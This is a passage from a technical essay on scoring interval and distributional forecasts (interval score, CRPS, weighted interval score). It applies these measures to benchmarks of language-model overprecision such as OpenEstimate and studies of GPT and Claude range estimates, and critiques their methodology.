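| 3.29 | 99.9% | 6.58 | 0.01 | 6.58 |

The best half-width is 1.645, which is the honest one. Halving it raises the expected score to 6.27 and doubling it raises the score to 6.58, so the two penalties are about the same. The penalty soon becomes much larger as the interval narrows further, and a single number scores almost four times as high as the honest interval. Moving the honest interval up by one standard deviation without changing its width reduces coverage to 74% and raises the expected score to 6.45.

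Small departures from the honest width raise the expected score only slightly, because the curve is flat near its minimum. A half-width of 1.5 gives 87% coverage and an expected score of 4.17, only 1% worse than the best. The score alone is therefore unlikely to distinguish a slightly overprecise forecaster from a calibrated one over a few dozen questions.

At the honest half-width the formula simplifies to (4σ/α) φ(z), where z is the number of standard deviations from the centre to each end. The expected score of an honest report is then proportional to σ, so a forecaster who is twice as uncertain can expect twice the loss. It also depends on the nominal level:

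| Nominal level | Cost of missing by one unit | Expected score of the honest interval, σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10 | 3.51 |
| 90% | 20 | 4.13 |
| 95% | 40 | 4.68 |
| 99% | 200 | 5.78 |

All four rows describe the same forecaster with the same knowledge, so an average score of 4.13 on 90% intervals is no better than 5.78 on 99% intervals. Interval scores are comparable only at the same level.

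### Sharpness subject to calibration

The interval score fits the principle of Gneiting and colleagues that forecasters should maximize sharpness subject to calibration. Their ideal and climatological forecasters are both calibrated, with standard deviations of 1 and 1.41. The expected scores of their 90% intervals are 4.13 and 5.83, and the ideal forecaster scores better only because it knows the daily mean. If the climatological forecaster copied the ideal forecaster's width without that knowledge, its coverage would fall to 75% and its score would worsen to 6.71.

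One could also apply the principle strictly, discarding every forecaster that is not calibrated and choosing the one with the narrowest intervals from the rest. Askanazi and colleagues object that this rule is too harsh. It rejects a forecaster that falls slightly short of the target coverage, however good its intervals are, and it cannot rank two forecasters that both fall short. That would be a serious drawback when scoring language models, since the models' intervals in the studies described earlier mostly covered far less than their nominal levels.

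The interval score can rank them because it lets sharpness compensate for some miscalibration. In the table above, the forecaster with a half-width of 1 has only 68% coverage, but its expected score of 5.33 is better than the 5.83 of the perfectly calibrated climatological forecaster. Whether this is the right order depends on what the intervals are for. Someone who considers a unit of missed distance 20 times as bad as a unit of width would prefer the first forecaster, but someone who needs a range that fails only one time in ten would not.

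*Better bootstrap t confidence intervals for the mean* (2025) contains a striking case of the same trade. It compares eleven ways of computing a 95% confidence interval for an average from ten random draws. The draws came from a skewed distribution with a true mean of 1, and the comparison used 10,000 such samples. Three of the methods did as follows:

| Method | Coverage | Average width | Interval score at 95% | Interval score at 99% |
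|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential weights | 89.4% | 1.23 | 1.90 | 4.58 |
| Power weights | 94.0% | 1.62 | 1.98 | 3.40 |
| Double-or-nothing weights | 98.8% | 4.70 | 4.77 | 5.04 |

The method with exponential weights had the best 95% interval score of the eleven methods, although it missed about twice as often as it should have. It missed by only about 0.16 on average, so each miss added a penalty equal to about 6 units of width. Switching to power weights would have increased the average width by 0.39 but reduced penalties by only 0.31.

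The paper calls this result unreasonable and suggests scoring the 95% intervals with the harsher 99% penalty, under which power weights tied for the best score. The guarantee of propriety does not apply to this comparison, because a confidence interval does not report anyone's belief about the mean. Even so, the example is a good reason to publish coverage alongside the score, since a low interval score does not guarantee that the ranges achieve their stated coverage.

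### Three intervals with the same coverage

Gneiting and Raftery used a simulation to show that coverage and average width can also mislead when reported together. They generated a long series of numbers in which the value after x is drawn from a normal distribution with mean x/2 and standard deviation |1 + x/2|. The next value is therefore easy to predict at some times and hard at others, and a forecaster who knows the rule can tell when.

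They compared three kinds of 95% interval, all from earlier work by Kabaila and He, on 100,000 forecasts. The first extends 1.96 standard deviations on each side of the mean of the correct bell curve for each forecast. The second is the same interval every time, based on the long-run distribution of the series. The third has the smallest possible average width for 95% coverage over the whole series.

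| Interval | Coverage | Average width | Average loss, as printed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct for each forecast | 95.01% | 4.00 | 9.55 |
| Same every time | 95.08% | 5.45 | 16.09 |
| Narrowest on average | 94.98% | 3.79 | 10.64 |

The printed losses appear to be twice what the formula gives. A correct 95% interval for a normal distribution is 3.92 standard deviations wide and has an expected score of 4.68 standard deviations, so intervals with an average width of 4.00 should score about 4.77 on average. Halving all the losses would not change the ranking.

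The three kinds have almost identical coverage, and anyone who chose by average width would pick the third. Its average width is smallest because its intervals are too narrow when the next value is hard to predict, which is when each extra point of coverage adds the most width. They are slightly too wide when prediction is easy. When the standard deviation is 0.5, the interval covers 98% of outcomes. Coverage falls to 82% at a standard deviation of 3 and to 62% at 5, and above 7.36 the interval shrinks to a single point. A forecaster would choose these intervals under the rule of width plus a fixed fine, with a fine of about 18.4.

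The narrowest intervals score worse because they miss by more. On the halved figures, both the narrowest and the correct intervals miss 5% of the time, but the average miss is about 0.8 for the narrowest and 0.4 for the correct ones. At a standard deviation of 0.5, the expected score is 2.46 for the narrowest intervals and 2.34 for the correct ones. At a standard deviation of 5, the scores are about 50.5 and 23.4.

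A language model with the same fault would give wide ranges on subjects where its uncertainty is small and very narrow ones where its uncertainty is large. For example, a test might ask for 90% ranges on 100 questions, 90 easy and 10 hard. The model's uncertainty is a bell curve, with a standard deviation of 1 for each easy question and 10 for each hard one. A model without the fault gives the correct 90% interval each time. The faulty model gives a range of three standard deviations on each side for the easy questions and a single number for the hard ones.

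| Model | Expected coverage | Average width | Expected interval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 90% | 6.25 | 7.84 |
| Faulty | 89.8% | 5.40 | 21.4 |

The faulty model has almost the same coverage and narrower ranges, but its expected loss is nearly three times as high. Its ranges are also narrowest on the hard questions, where users most need warning. Measuring coverage separately for easy and hard questions would reveal the problem, since coverage would be close to 100% on the easy ones and close to 0% on the hard ones. In a real test, however, someone would first have to work out which questions the model finds hard, and the widths of its ranges would be misleading.

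## CRPS and the distribution the model did not give

The interval score depends on only two quantiles of a forecast, not on how the forecaster spreads probability between and beyond them. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) evaluates the whole predictive distribution. Weather and river forecasters rely on it heavily, although *A Hydrologist’s Guide to the CRPS*, from the European weather centre ECMWF, says many users still find it unintuitive. This may be partly because textbooks write it in three ways that look unrelated.

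### Three forms of one score

If a forecaster gives 20 and 40 a 50% chance each and the true value is 30, all three forms of the CRPS give a score of 5.

The usual definition compares the forecaster's cumulative distribution function F with that of someone who knew the truth y, which jumps from 0 to 1 at y:

CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(x) − 1{x ≥ y})² dx

1{x ≥ y} equals 1 when x is at least y and 0 otherwise. At each threshold x, the squared gap is the Brier score for whether the quantity is x or less. The CRPS adds up these Brier scores over all thresholds. In the example, F equals 0.5 between 20 and 40, so the gap is 0.5 across those 20 units and the score is 20 × 0.5² = 5.

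The next form uses distances between random draws:

CRPS(F, y) = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|

X and X′ are independent draws from the forecast, and E means the average. The first term is the average distance from a draw to the truth, and the second rewards spread by subtracting half the average distance between two draws. In the example, every draw is 10 away from the truth. Two draws are 20 apart half the time and equal otherwise, so they are 10 apart on average, and the score is 10 − 5 = 5. Without the second term, a forecaster would do best by putting all its probability on the median. If the second term were not halved, the forecaster could lower its expected loss without limit by stating an ever wider distribution.

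The last form adds up the quantile losses behind the interval score, over every level τ from 0 to 1:

CRPS(F, y) = 2 ∫ (quantile loss at level τ) dτ

In the example, every quantile below the median is 20, with a loss of 10τ, and every quantile above it is 40, with a loss of 10(1 − τ). Integrating the losses over τ gives 2.5, and doubling that gives 5 again.

If a forecaster puts all its probability on one number, X and X′ are always equal, so the credit for spread is zero and the CRPS equals the absolute error. Gneiting and Raftery point out that single-number forecasts can therefore be compared directly with full distributions, in the units of the quantity being forecast. In the example, a forecaster who had said only "20" would have scored 10.

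The CRPS is strictly proper for all distributions with a finite mean. A forecaster who believes G but reports F has an extra expected loss of ∫ (F(x) − G(x))² dx, which is zero only if F and G are the same. If G has no finite mean, every report may have an infinite expected loss.

For a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, Gneiting and Raftery give an exact formula. With z = (y − μ)/σ, and φ and Φ as the standard bell curve's density and cumulative distribution function, it is

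CRPS = σ [ z(2Φ(z) − 1) + 2φ(z) − 1/√π ]

The score is 0.23σ when the truth falls at the centre and averages 0.56σ when the forecast distribution is correct. Far from the centre, it grows by about one unit for each unit of error, so a badly wrong forecast scores about the same as a single-number forecast that misses by the same amount.

### The weighted interval score

During the COVID-19 pandemic, dozens of teams sent forecasts of deaths and hospital admissions to a shared archive, the COVID-19 Forecast Hub. They submitted medians and central intervals, which suited quantities whose size varied enormously between places, but nobody could compute an exact CRPS from them. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, explained how to approximate it. For a median m and K intervals, where the k-th has nominal level 1 − αₖ, the weighted interval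 score is

WIS = [ ½|y − m| + Σ (αₖ/2) × (interval score k) ] / (K + ½)

The weights cancel the factor 2/α in the interval score, so the WIS is twice the average quantile loss over the 2K + 1 quantiles. As the number of evenly spaced levels grows, that average approaches the integral in the third form of the CRPS. With no intervals, the WIS is the absolute error of the median.

The Hub collected the median and eleven intervals, from 10% to 98%, which make 23 quantiles in total. When Bracher and colleagues rescored 26 models from an earlier influenza competition in this format, the models' average WIS and CRPS agreed almost perfectly. Agreement with the logarithmic score was only moderate, partly because two models had fairly accurate centres but tails that were too thin. *EpiFlow* (2026), a study of disease forecasting from wastewater, calls the WIS the field's de facto standard.

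The CRPS and the WIS are sensitive to distance, which means that they give credit for probability near the truth. Bracher and colleagues illustrate this with two forecasts of a count that turns out to be 190. Forecast F has a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 31, while G has a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of 27. F has a slightly better logarithmic score because its heavier tail gives 190 a little more probability. G has the better (lower) WIS, at 88.9 against 105.3 for F, according to the 2022 *Correction* to the paper. A hospital that prepared for the 95% quantile would have had 128 beds under G and 118 under F, so G would have been more useful, though still badly short. Whether such leniency is right depends on how much harm a single disastrous forecast does.

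### One interval fits many distributions

The CRPS requires a full distribution, but a model that states one interval gives only two quantiles. Whoever computes the score must fill in the rest, and how they do so can affect the score more than anything the model wrote.

Suppose a model gives a 90% interval of 1 to 1000 for a quantity whose true value is 30. An evaluator might fit a bell curve with its 5% quantile at 1 and its 95% quantile at 1000. This curve has a mean of 500.5, a standard deviation of 303.7 and a CRPS of about 315. Another evaluator might fit a log-normal distribution, which is a bell curve for the logarithm of the quantity. With the same two quantiles, its median is 31.6 and its CRPS is about 29.

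The table also includes two cruder choices. Both place 5% of the probability exactly on each endpoint and spread the remaining 90% evenly between them, one on the ordinary scale and the other on the logarithmic scale.

| Distribution fitted to "1 to 1000" | CRPS if the truth is 30 | CRPS if the truth is 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 315 | 71 |
| Even spread | 292 | 92 |
| Log-normal | 29 | 321 |
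| Even spread on the log scale | 41 | 279 |

The scale matters much more than the detailed shape. The log-normal does not always score better than the normal, since its CRPS is more than four times as high if the truth is 500. The interval score is 999 in all eight cases, because it uses only what the model stated.

Some of these distributions are implausible. If the quantity is a number of employees, for example, the fitted bell curve gives almost a 5% chance to impossible negative values. But a model that wrote "1 to 1000" may have represented either kind of distribution, or none, and a benchmark that fits one family to every answer will favour models whose endpoints suit that family. Evaluators who have only one interval per question can avoid this problem by using the interval score. If they want a CRPS, they need to ask the model for more of its distribution.

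### Asking for several quantiles

Having a stated median as well helps a great deal. If the model in the example had also given a median of 32, the WIS would be 34, and with a median of 500 it would be 190, with no fitted curve needed for either score.

Using more quantiles improves the approximation, but the choice of levels and weights introduces its own error. *Cluster-Aware Conformal Calibration for Spatio-Temporal Distributional Prediction* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2026) approximates the CRPS for air-pollution forecasts from the 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95% quantiles. It weights each quantile loss by the range of levels it represents, giving weights of 0.1, 0.225, 0.25, 0.225 and 0.1. These sum to 0.9 because the rule leaves out the levels below 5% and above 95%.

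Zamo and Naveau (2017), in *Estimation of the Continuous Ranked Probability Score with Limited Information*, tested several approximations on distributions whose exact CRPS they could calculate. For M equally weighted quantiles, they recommend the levels 0.5/M, 1.5/M and so on, which are 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% when M is five. The next table applies the schemes to a forecaster whose bell curve is correct and has a standard deviation of 1. The forecaster's exact expected CRPS is 0.564.

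| Quantiles | Weights | Expected score | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 25, 50, 75, 95% | Equal | 0.496 | −12% |
| 5, 25, 50, 75, 95% | By stretch of levels | 0.527 | −7% |
| 10, 30, 50, 70, 90% | Equal | 0.578 | +2% |
| The Forecast Hub's 23 | Equal | 0.503 | −11% |

The Hub's 23 quantiles do worse here than five well-chosen ones. Four of them lie at or beyond the 2.5% and 97.5% levels, where a correct forecast usually has small losses, and equal weighting counts those losses too heavily. Bracher and colleagues acknowledge that their levels put slightly more weight on the tails than the CRPS does. The error does little harm when all forecasters submit the same quantiles, but it would matter if someone compared one model's WIS with another's exact CRPS, because an 11% gap could easily exceed the difference between the models.

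A set of quantiles does not specify the shape of the distribution beyond the lowest and highest ones. Bracher and colleagues give this as a reason for not approximating the logarithmic score from intervals, since the result would depend on strong assumptions about the tails. The CRPS is less sensitive to these assumptions because it penalizes distant misses only in proportion to their distance.

### Asking for a named distribution

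A model can also name a family of distributions and state its parameters, such as "normal, mean 80, standard deviation 5". The evaluator then has a complete distribution and usually an exact formula for its CRPS. *Evaluating probabilistic forecasts with the R package scoringRules* (Jordan, Krüger and Lerch, 2017) lists more than a dozen families for which the software computes the CRPS directly, including the normal, the log-normal and the beta, a flexible family for proportions.

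This removes the numerical error, but the model has to translate its forecast into parameters that few people use in conversation. For a log-normal distribution, μ is the logarithm of the median. The model should write 3.4 for a median of 30 dollars, because writing 30 would give a median of about 10 trillion dollars. The choice of family also fixes the shape of the tails, which the model may not have accounted for. A normal distribution chosen because it fits the middle of the forecast also assigns almost no probability to values five or more standard deviations from the mean.

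### Sampling repeated answers

Another method asks the question many times in separate conversations and treats the answers as draws from a distribution. For M answers x₁ to x_M, the second form of the CRPS becomes

CRPS estimate = (1/M) Σ |xᵢ − y| − (1/2M²) Σ Σ |xᵢ − xⱼ|

The double sum covers all pairs, including each answer paired with itself. These M self-pairs always have a distance of zero, so they reduce the credit for spread and make the estimate too high on average. The excess is half the average distance between two independent draws, divided by M. If the forecaster's distribution is correct, this excess is exactly 1/M of the true expected score, so using five answers inflates the score by 20% on average.

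The same flaw also rewards overconfidence, as Roberts (2026) notes in *Ensemble-size-dependence of deep-learning post-processing methods*. If the truth follows a bell curve, it is possible to work out what spread of answers gets the best expected score:

| Number of answers | Inflation of a correct forecaster's score | Best spread, as a share of the honest spread |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 38% |
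| 5 | 20% | 69% |
| 10 | 10% | 83% |
| 50 | 2% | 96% |

A benchmark that samples five answers per question would therefore favour a model whose answers vary about 30% less than they should. Leaving out the self-pairs and dividing the double sum by 2M(M − 1) instead of 2M² corrects this, making the estimate right on average for two or more independent answers.

The corrected score is right only on average. With two answers, it is zero whenever the truth falls between them, however far apart they are. Zamo and Naveau found that neither the corrected nor the uncorrected score is accurate for a single question. In their main example, the corrected estimate was off by more than 10% at least half the time with fewer than 50 draws, and going from 100 draws to 300 reduced the typical error only from about 7% to 4%. Averages over many questions were much more reliable. Zamo and Naveau recommend the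 corrected score for estimating how good the underlying distribution is, and the uncorrected one for judging the particular set of values that users receive.

The correction also assumes that the answers are independent. Roberts studied weather forecasts in which a program adjusts each simulation based on the others. Optimizing the corrected score made the simulations too spread out, even though the score appeared to improve.

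The same thing could happen with a language model that lists several guesses in one reply, because the earlier guesses are in its context and it may choose later ones to differ from them. Suppose a model gives 20 and 40 a 50% probability each and always lists both. If the true value is 30, the corrected score is 0 and the uncorrected score is 5, which is the exact CRPS. The correction is unnecessary here because the two numbers are well-placed quantiles of the model's distribution rather than random draws. *WeatherNext 3* (2026), which describes a global weather model, keeps the uncorrected version partly because its simulations are not independent draws. According to the paper, the difference is small with about 50 simulations.

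The same model can get very different scores depending on how a distribution is extracted from it. In *LLM Flow Processes for Text-Conditioned Regression*, Biggs and Willis (2026) had the model Qwen-3.6-27B continue series of numbers. One method sampled each series point by point, so that every number depended on those already generated. The other read the model's token probabilities separately at each point. On measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide, the sampled series had a CRPS of 1.52 and the separate probabilities 0.62. On a simple step function, the sampled series scored better, with 0.01 against 0.12. A language model's CRPS therefore depends on both the model and the extraction method, and a table that names only the model is incomplete.

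### OpenEstimate

In *OPENESTIMATE*, Renda, Ross and colleagues (2025) had language models write named distributions and their parameters. The benchmark has 178 statistics from three datasets: 43 about pay from the job site Glassdoor, 61 about companies from the investment database PitchBook, and 74 about health from NHANES, a US government survey.

Most of the statistics are averages for narrow groups, such as the mean weight of adults who have diabetes, take medication for depression and have cholesterol above a threshold. A program picked up to three such conditions at random and kept only those that shifted the average by at least 5%. Few of these numbers are likely to appear in a model's training text, but someone who knows the field could still estimate them sensibly.

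In the prompt, models were told to give their uncertainty about the average and not to describe the variation between individuals. The distinction matters because weights vary by tens of kilograms between people, while a well-informed estimate of a group's mean weight might be uncertain by only a few. Models chose a normal, log-normal or beta distribution and wrote its parameters between tags.

Renda and colleagues compared each distribution with a baseline built from five real records, such as five patients or five job postings. They drew the records at random from the group in question and combined them with a very wide starting distribution. They repeated the draw many times and averaged the baseline's CRPS. The table shows each model's average CRPS divided by the baseline's, so a ratio above 1 means that the model did worse than the baseline.

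| Model | PitchBook | NHANES | Glassdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 1.01 | 1.17 | 2.42 |
| o3-mini | 0.99 | 1.35 | 3.17 |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.04 | 1.65 | 2.50 |
| GPT-4o | 1.10 | 1.86 | 3.31 |
| Llama-3-70B | 1.13 | 2.76 | 4.56 |
| Llama-3-8B | 2.74 | 19.17 | 10.56 |

The baseline had the better score in 17 of the 18 comparisons. All six models are now old, so these results are weak evidence of what current models can do. The most extreme figures come from Llama-3-8B, which misinterpreted the instructions about units. Renda and colleagues left it out of their main analysis because its average error was orders of magnitude larger than the others'. Its ratio of 19.17 on NHANES mostly reflects the unit error rather than poor estimates of its own uncertainty.

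The models' answers were still useful when combined with data. When Renda and colleagues started from o4-mini's distribution and added five records, the estimate was closer to the truth than the baseline's about 70% of the time in each dataset.

The experiment also tested different prompts with GPT-4o and o4-mini. One prompt asked for the parameters directly, another for five quantiles, and a third for a mean and a standard deviation. Other tests changed the system prompt and the settings for randomness or reasoning effort. None of these changes had a consequential effect on accuracy or calibration, which is some reassurance that the results do not depend on one odd prompt. But every format had the model choose from the same three distribution families, so the experiment doesn't show that repeated sampling, or quantiles without a named family, would give the same results.

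### CRPS under the heading of calibration

A low CRPS can come from good calibration, more information, or both. The ideal and climatological forecasters described earlier are equally well calibrated, yet their expected scores are 0.56 and 0.80. Renda and colleagues present the CRPS as their measure of calibration and introduce the table by saying that larger models and reasoning models tend to be better calibrated, but the table does not establish this.

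A forecast can have a better score but worse coverage. Bracher and colleagues compared one-week-ahead influenza forecasts from two models, SARIMA and KCDE, whose intervals were about equally wide. SARIMA's 80% intervals contained 88% of the outcomes, and KCDE's contained all of them. KCDE's coverage was further from 80%, but its average WIS was better, at 0.25 percentage points against 0.35, because its intervals were better placed. Jordan and colleagues treat scores as tools for comparing forecasts and leave separate checks to determine whether a forecast is adequate in itself. Biggs and Willis write only that the CRPS "captures some degree of calibration", and they report a second measure that responds more strongly to overconfidence.

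The PitchBook results show that a model can be poorly calibrated and still have a CRPS close to the baseline's. Five of the six models in the PitchBook column are within 13% of the baseline, but Renda and colleagues also found that the models were consistently more confident than the baseline and less accurate. Even for the best models, it took three standard deviations on either side of the mean to include 80% of the true values, whereas a calibrated bell curve needs only 1.28.

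For example, suppose the baseline's bell curve has a standard deviation of 40 and its centre misses the truth by 10, which gives a CRPS of 10.3. A model's curve has a standard deviation of 5 and its centre misses by 12, which gives a CRPS of 9.2. The model gets the better score even though it is less accurate and much more confident, with the truth 2.4 standard deviations from its centre. The model's score is below its absolute error of 12, while the baseline's is slightly above its absolute error of 10 because the baseline's curve is much wider than it needed to be.

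Renda and colleagues checked calibration directly by dividing each stated distribution into quarters of equal probability and counting how often the true value fell into each. For a calibrated model, each quarter would contain 25% of the true values. All the models had more than 25% in the lowest quarter, which means they systematically guessed too high. On PitchBook, the highest quarter also had more than 25%. These counts measure calibration, while the CRPS ratio is better read as a measure of overall forecast quality.

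### Averages in raw units

Another weakness of the ratios is that statistics measured on larger scales can dominate them. Renda and colleagues average the CRPS over all the statistics in a dataset before dividing, and the CRPS, like the interval score, has the units of the quantity. In NHANES, total cholesterol is typically near 190 milligrams per decilitre, while proportions lie between 0 and 1.

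Suppose a dataset contains just one statistic of each kind:

| Statistic | Model's CRPS | Baseline's CRPS | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of people with diabetes | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.2 |
| Mean cholesterol | 15 | 10 | 1.5 |
| Average of both | 7.505 | 5.025 | 1.49 |

The model is five times better on diabetes, but this has almost no effect on the overall ratio. The model would appear clearly ahead if the two ratios were combined by their geometric mean, which is 0.55. Stating the diabetes share as a percentage would multiply both diabetes scores by 100 and bring the overall ratio down to 1.07, even though the forecasts would be the same.

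A similar effect may explain the NHANES result, where o4-mini's central estimate was closer to the truth than the baseline's for 74% of the statistics, yet its CRPS ratio was 1.17. A minority of the statistics must have outweighed the rest, either because the model missed them badly or because their units are large.

It is sometimes reasonable for large numbers to dominate an average score. Bracher and colleagues defend this for epidemics, where forecasting 200 deaths when 400 occur is a worse failure than forecasting 2 when 4 occur. Their argument works because every forecast is a count of the same thing, so it does not extend to an average of scores for cholesterol levels and proportions. Nane and Cooke (2024), in *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data*, propose a version of the CRPS that does not depend on the scale of measurement.

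Units may affect the baseline too. For normal distributions, its starting point has a mean of 0 and a variance of 100,000, or a standard deviation of about 316. Renda and colleagues call this flat, which is practically true for weights in kilograms but not always for company funding in millions of dollars. If funding in some group has a standard deviation of 1,000, the average of five companies has a variance of 200,000, twice that of the starting point. The standard calculation would then pull the baseline's estimate two-thirds of the way from the five companies' average towards zero. This would make the baseline easier to match, which could be part of the reason why almost every model comes close to it on PitchBook.

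## What a written range reports

The interval score needs no fitted curve, but it rewards honest reports only if the model's two numbers represent the 5% and 95% quantiles of a belief. A request for a range that is "90% sure" to contain the truth doesn't specify those quantiles. A model may give another kind of 90% range, or nearly the same range whatever confidence level is requested. Errors can also occur when the model writes the numbers as text, or the range can reflect people's preference for narrow ranges in ordinary conversation.

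### Which 90% range

Suppose a forecaster believes that a waiting time follows an exponential distribution with a mean of one hour, so shorter waits are more likely than longer ones. The shortest 90% range starts at zero and leaves out only the longest waits, whereas the central 90% range also leaves out the very shortest.

| Range | Endpoints (hours) | Width | Expected penalty | Expected interval score |
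|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central | 0.05 to 3.00 | 2.94 | 1.03 | 3.97 |
| Shortest | 0 to 2.30 | 2.30 | 2.00 | 4.30 |

Both ranges are honest answers to "90% sure it lies between", and both contain the true value 90% of the time if the belief is right. The forecaster who gives the shortest range still expects a score 8% worse than the other forecaster's.

The central and shortest 90% ranges are the same for a symmetric belief with a single peak, such as a bell curve, but they can differ widely for quantities that might span several powers of ten. The pennies forecaster from the start, whose belief about the logarithm of the number is close to a bell curve, has a central range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁵. The shortest range, measured in pennies, runs from about 3 × 10¹¹ to 6 × 10¹⁴. A benchmark that scores logarithms would give the central range an expected score of 2.51 powers of ten and the shortest range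 3.84, although both come from the same belief. The central range is the same whether it is worked out in pennies or in logarithms, because the logarithm of a quantity's 5% quantile is the 5% quantile of its logarithm, and likewise for the 95% quantile.

For many classes of beliefs, there is no different score for people who prefer the shortest range. Brehmer and Gneiting show why with an example from earlier work. Suppose one belief spreads 90% of its probability evenly between 0 and 1 and the other 10% between 2 and 5, so its shortest 90% range is 0 to 1. Another belief spreads the 90% evenly between 0 and 2 instead, so its shortest 90% range is 0 to 2.

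If a forecaster gives the narrower belief a 99% chance and the wider one 1%, the range from 0 to 1 holds only 89.55% of the probability, so the shortest 90% range jumps to 0 to 2. Expected scores can't jump like that, because they change linearly with the weight on each belief. A score that rewarded the shortest 90% range would have to favour 0 to 1 over 0 to 2 by some margin under the narrower belief. A small enough weight on the wider belief wouldn't erase that margin, so 0 to 1 would still have the better expected score even though it would no longer be a 90% range.

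The proof covers any class that contains a distribution with gaps on both sides of its shortest range, along with shifted, stretched and mixed versions of that distribution. It also covers single-peaked distributions of counts. Brehmer and Gneiting leave open whether a suitable score exists for mixtures of bell curves. They also show that no score works if the forecaster may choose any range that holds 90% of the probability and is no longer than it needs to be. Such a range is close to what "90% sure it lies between" literally means.

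An evaluator who plans to use the interval score should therefore ask for the two quantiles. Few prompts do, and those used by Hobor and colleagues and by Qin and Andriushchenko name only a level. An evaluator can't tell from coverage which kind of range a model gave, but the side on which the misses fall is some evidence. In the waiting-time example, the central range misses equally often on each side, while the shortest range misses only when the wait is long. This evidence is weak because ranges centred in the wrong place also miss mostly on one side.

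### Response to the stated level

If the endpoints are quantiles, the range must widen as the confidence level rises. For a normal distribution, the 95% range is 2.33 times as wide as the 60% range. *Gauging Overprecision in LLMs* (Bahaj, Rahimi and colleagues, 2025) tested how OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o-mini respond to the confidence level.

They took questions with plain numeric answers from existing tests: 3,262 from FinQA, which is about company financial reports, 2,058 from two sets of medical questions, and 1,606 from MMLU, a test of general and academic knowledge. Where the original was multiple choice, they removed the options. They asked for ranges at 60%, 70%, 80%, 90% and 95%, running each prompt five times, with and without an instruction to reason step by step. These are the results without that instruction:

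| Questions | Model | Coverage at 60% | Coverage at 95% | Correlation between level and width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FinQA | GPT-3.5-turbo | 7.4% | 6.2% | −0.009 |
| FinQA | GPT-4o-mini | 17.0% | 21.1% | −0.002 |
| Medical | GPT-3.5-turbo | 49.4% | 48.3% | −0.005 |
| Medical | GPT-4o-mini | 60.4% | 60.3% | 0.010 |
| MMLU | GPT-3.5-turbo | 60.0% | 59.4% | 0.003 |
| MMLU | GPT-4o-mini | 68.9% | 67.1% | −0.005 |

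Coverage should have risen by 35 percentage points between the 60% and 95% levels, but it rose by four points in one row and fell slightly in the other five. Asking GPT-4o-mini to reason step by step made far more difference, raising its average coverage on MMLU from 68% to 80%.

The overprecision that Bahaj and colleagues report does not hold at every confidence level. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o-mini's 60% and 80% ranges on MMLU each contained the truth 81% of the time, so the 60% ranges were too wide for their level. An evaluator who tested only the 80% level would have found the model almost perfectly calibrated.

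Two details of the set-up make the results harder to interpret. The prompt format in the paper includes the question but has no place for the financial report that a FinQA question refers to. If the models didn't see the reports, the very low coverage on FinQA mostly reflects missing information. The prompt also rightly defines the endpoints by their tail probabilities, but the printed formula is wrong. For a level of c percent, it gives the chance of a value below the lower bound, and likewise above the upper bound, as 100 − c/2 percent. At the 90% level that is 55% on each side instead of 5%, so the lower bound would have to be above the upper one. The mistake may be only in the paper. If the models received it too, their instructions were contradictory, although the next sentence of the prompt correctly specified 90% confidence.

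The near-zero correlations provide almost no evidence that the models ignored the level, because Bahaj and colleagues correlated the level with the raw width of every range in a dataset, and the answers differ hugely in size. The largest answer in MMLU is 9.8 trillion.

A model can respond perfectly to the confidence level and still show almost no correlation between level and raw width. For example, its uncertainty on 1,000 questions might follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 on 999 questions and a million on the last. Every range would be 2.33 times as wide at 95% as at 60%, but the correlation over all the answers would be only 0.009, because widths vary far more between questions than between levels. Comparing the widths at two levels for the same question, and averaging the ratios, would avoid this problem.

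The flat coverage is better evidence, though it doesn't prove that the widths stayed the same. A model whose answers are almost exact on 60% of questions and wrong by a factor of ten on the rest could double the width of every range without containing any more true values. Bahaj and colleagues also calculated relative widths, dividing each width by the larger endpoint. The ranges were relatively widest on FinQA, where coverage was lowest, and narrowest on MMLU, where it was highest. This suggests the models widened their ranges on harder material. But those figures average over the five levels, so they can't show whether the relative widths changed with the level.

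Both models are now old, and newer ones do respond to the requested level. Qin and Andriushchenko asked GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro for ranges at 80%, 90% and 95%. All three widened their ranges as the level rose, but not enough, and the shortfall in coverage grew with the level. Ranges from GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 contained the true value less often when the prompt stated no level than when it asked for 90%, so the number in the prompt has some effect.

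Qin and Andriushchenko also found that every model gave wider ranges where its errors were larger. Part of this otherwise encouraging pattern may come from the arithmetic, because they divided both the width and the error by the true value. Suppose a model always writes a range of 10% on either side of its estimate. When the estimate is right, the width is 20% of the truth and the error is zero. When the estimate is ten times too high, the width is 200% of the truth and the error is 900%. The two measures rise together even though the model never adjusts its width relative to its estimate.

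A stated confidence or range can score well on ordinary measures even if it reflects little besides the difficulty of the question. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) showed this for confidence in single answers. In a simulation, a method that was given each question's difficulty and ignored the answer had an almost perfect calibration error of 0.01. The paper also tested ten real methods on eleven language models. Most gave steady confidence when the prompt or the answer was reworded, but did poorly at giving different confidence to answers with different meanings. Ranges need a similar pair of tests, because a range should stay the same when the request is reworded and change when the requested confidence level changes.

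### From numbers to text

Even a model with exact quantiles has to write them in a form that a program can read, and the effect of rounding depends on that form. Epstein and colleagues use whole powers of ten for both ranges and answers. The pennies forecaster's honest 90% range in this format is 13 to 15, but the rounded true exponent would fall in that range about 98.6% of the time under the forecaster's belief, because everything from 10¹²·⁵ to 10¹⁵·⁵ rounds to 13, 14 or 15. Rounding of this kind raises an honest forecaster's coverage, so it can't explain why the models' coverage on this benchmark was so low.

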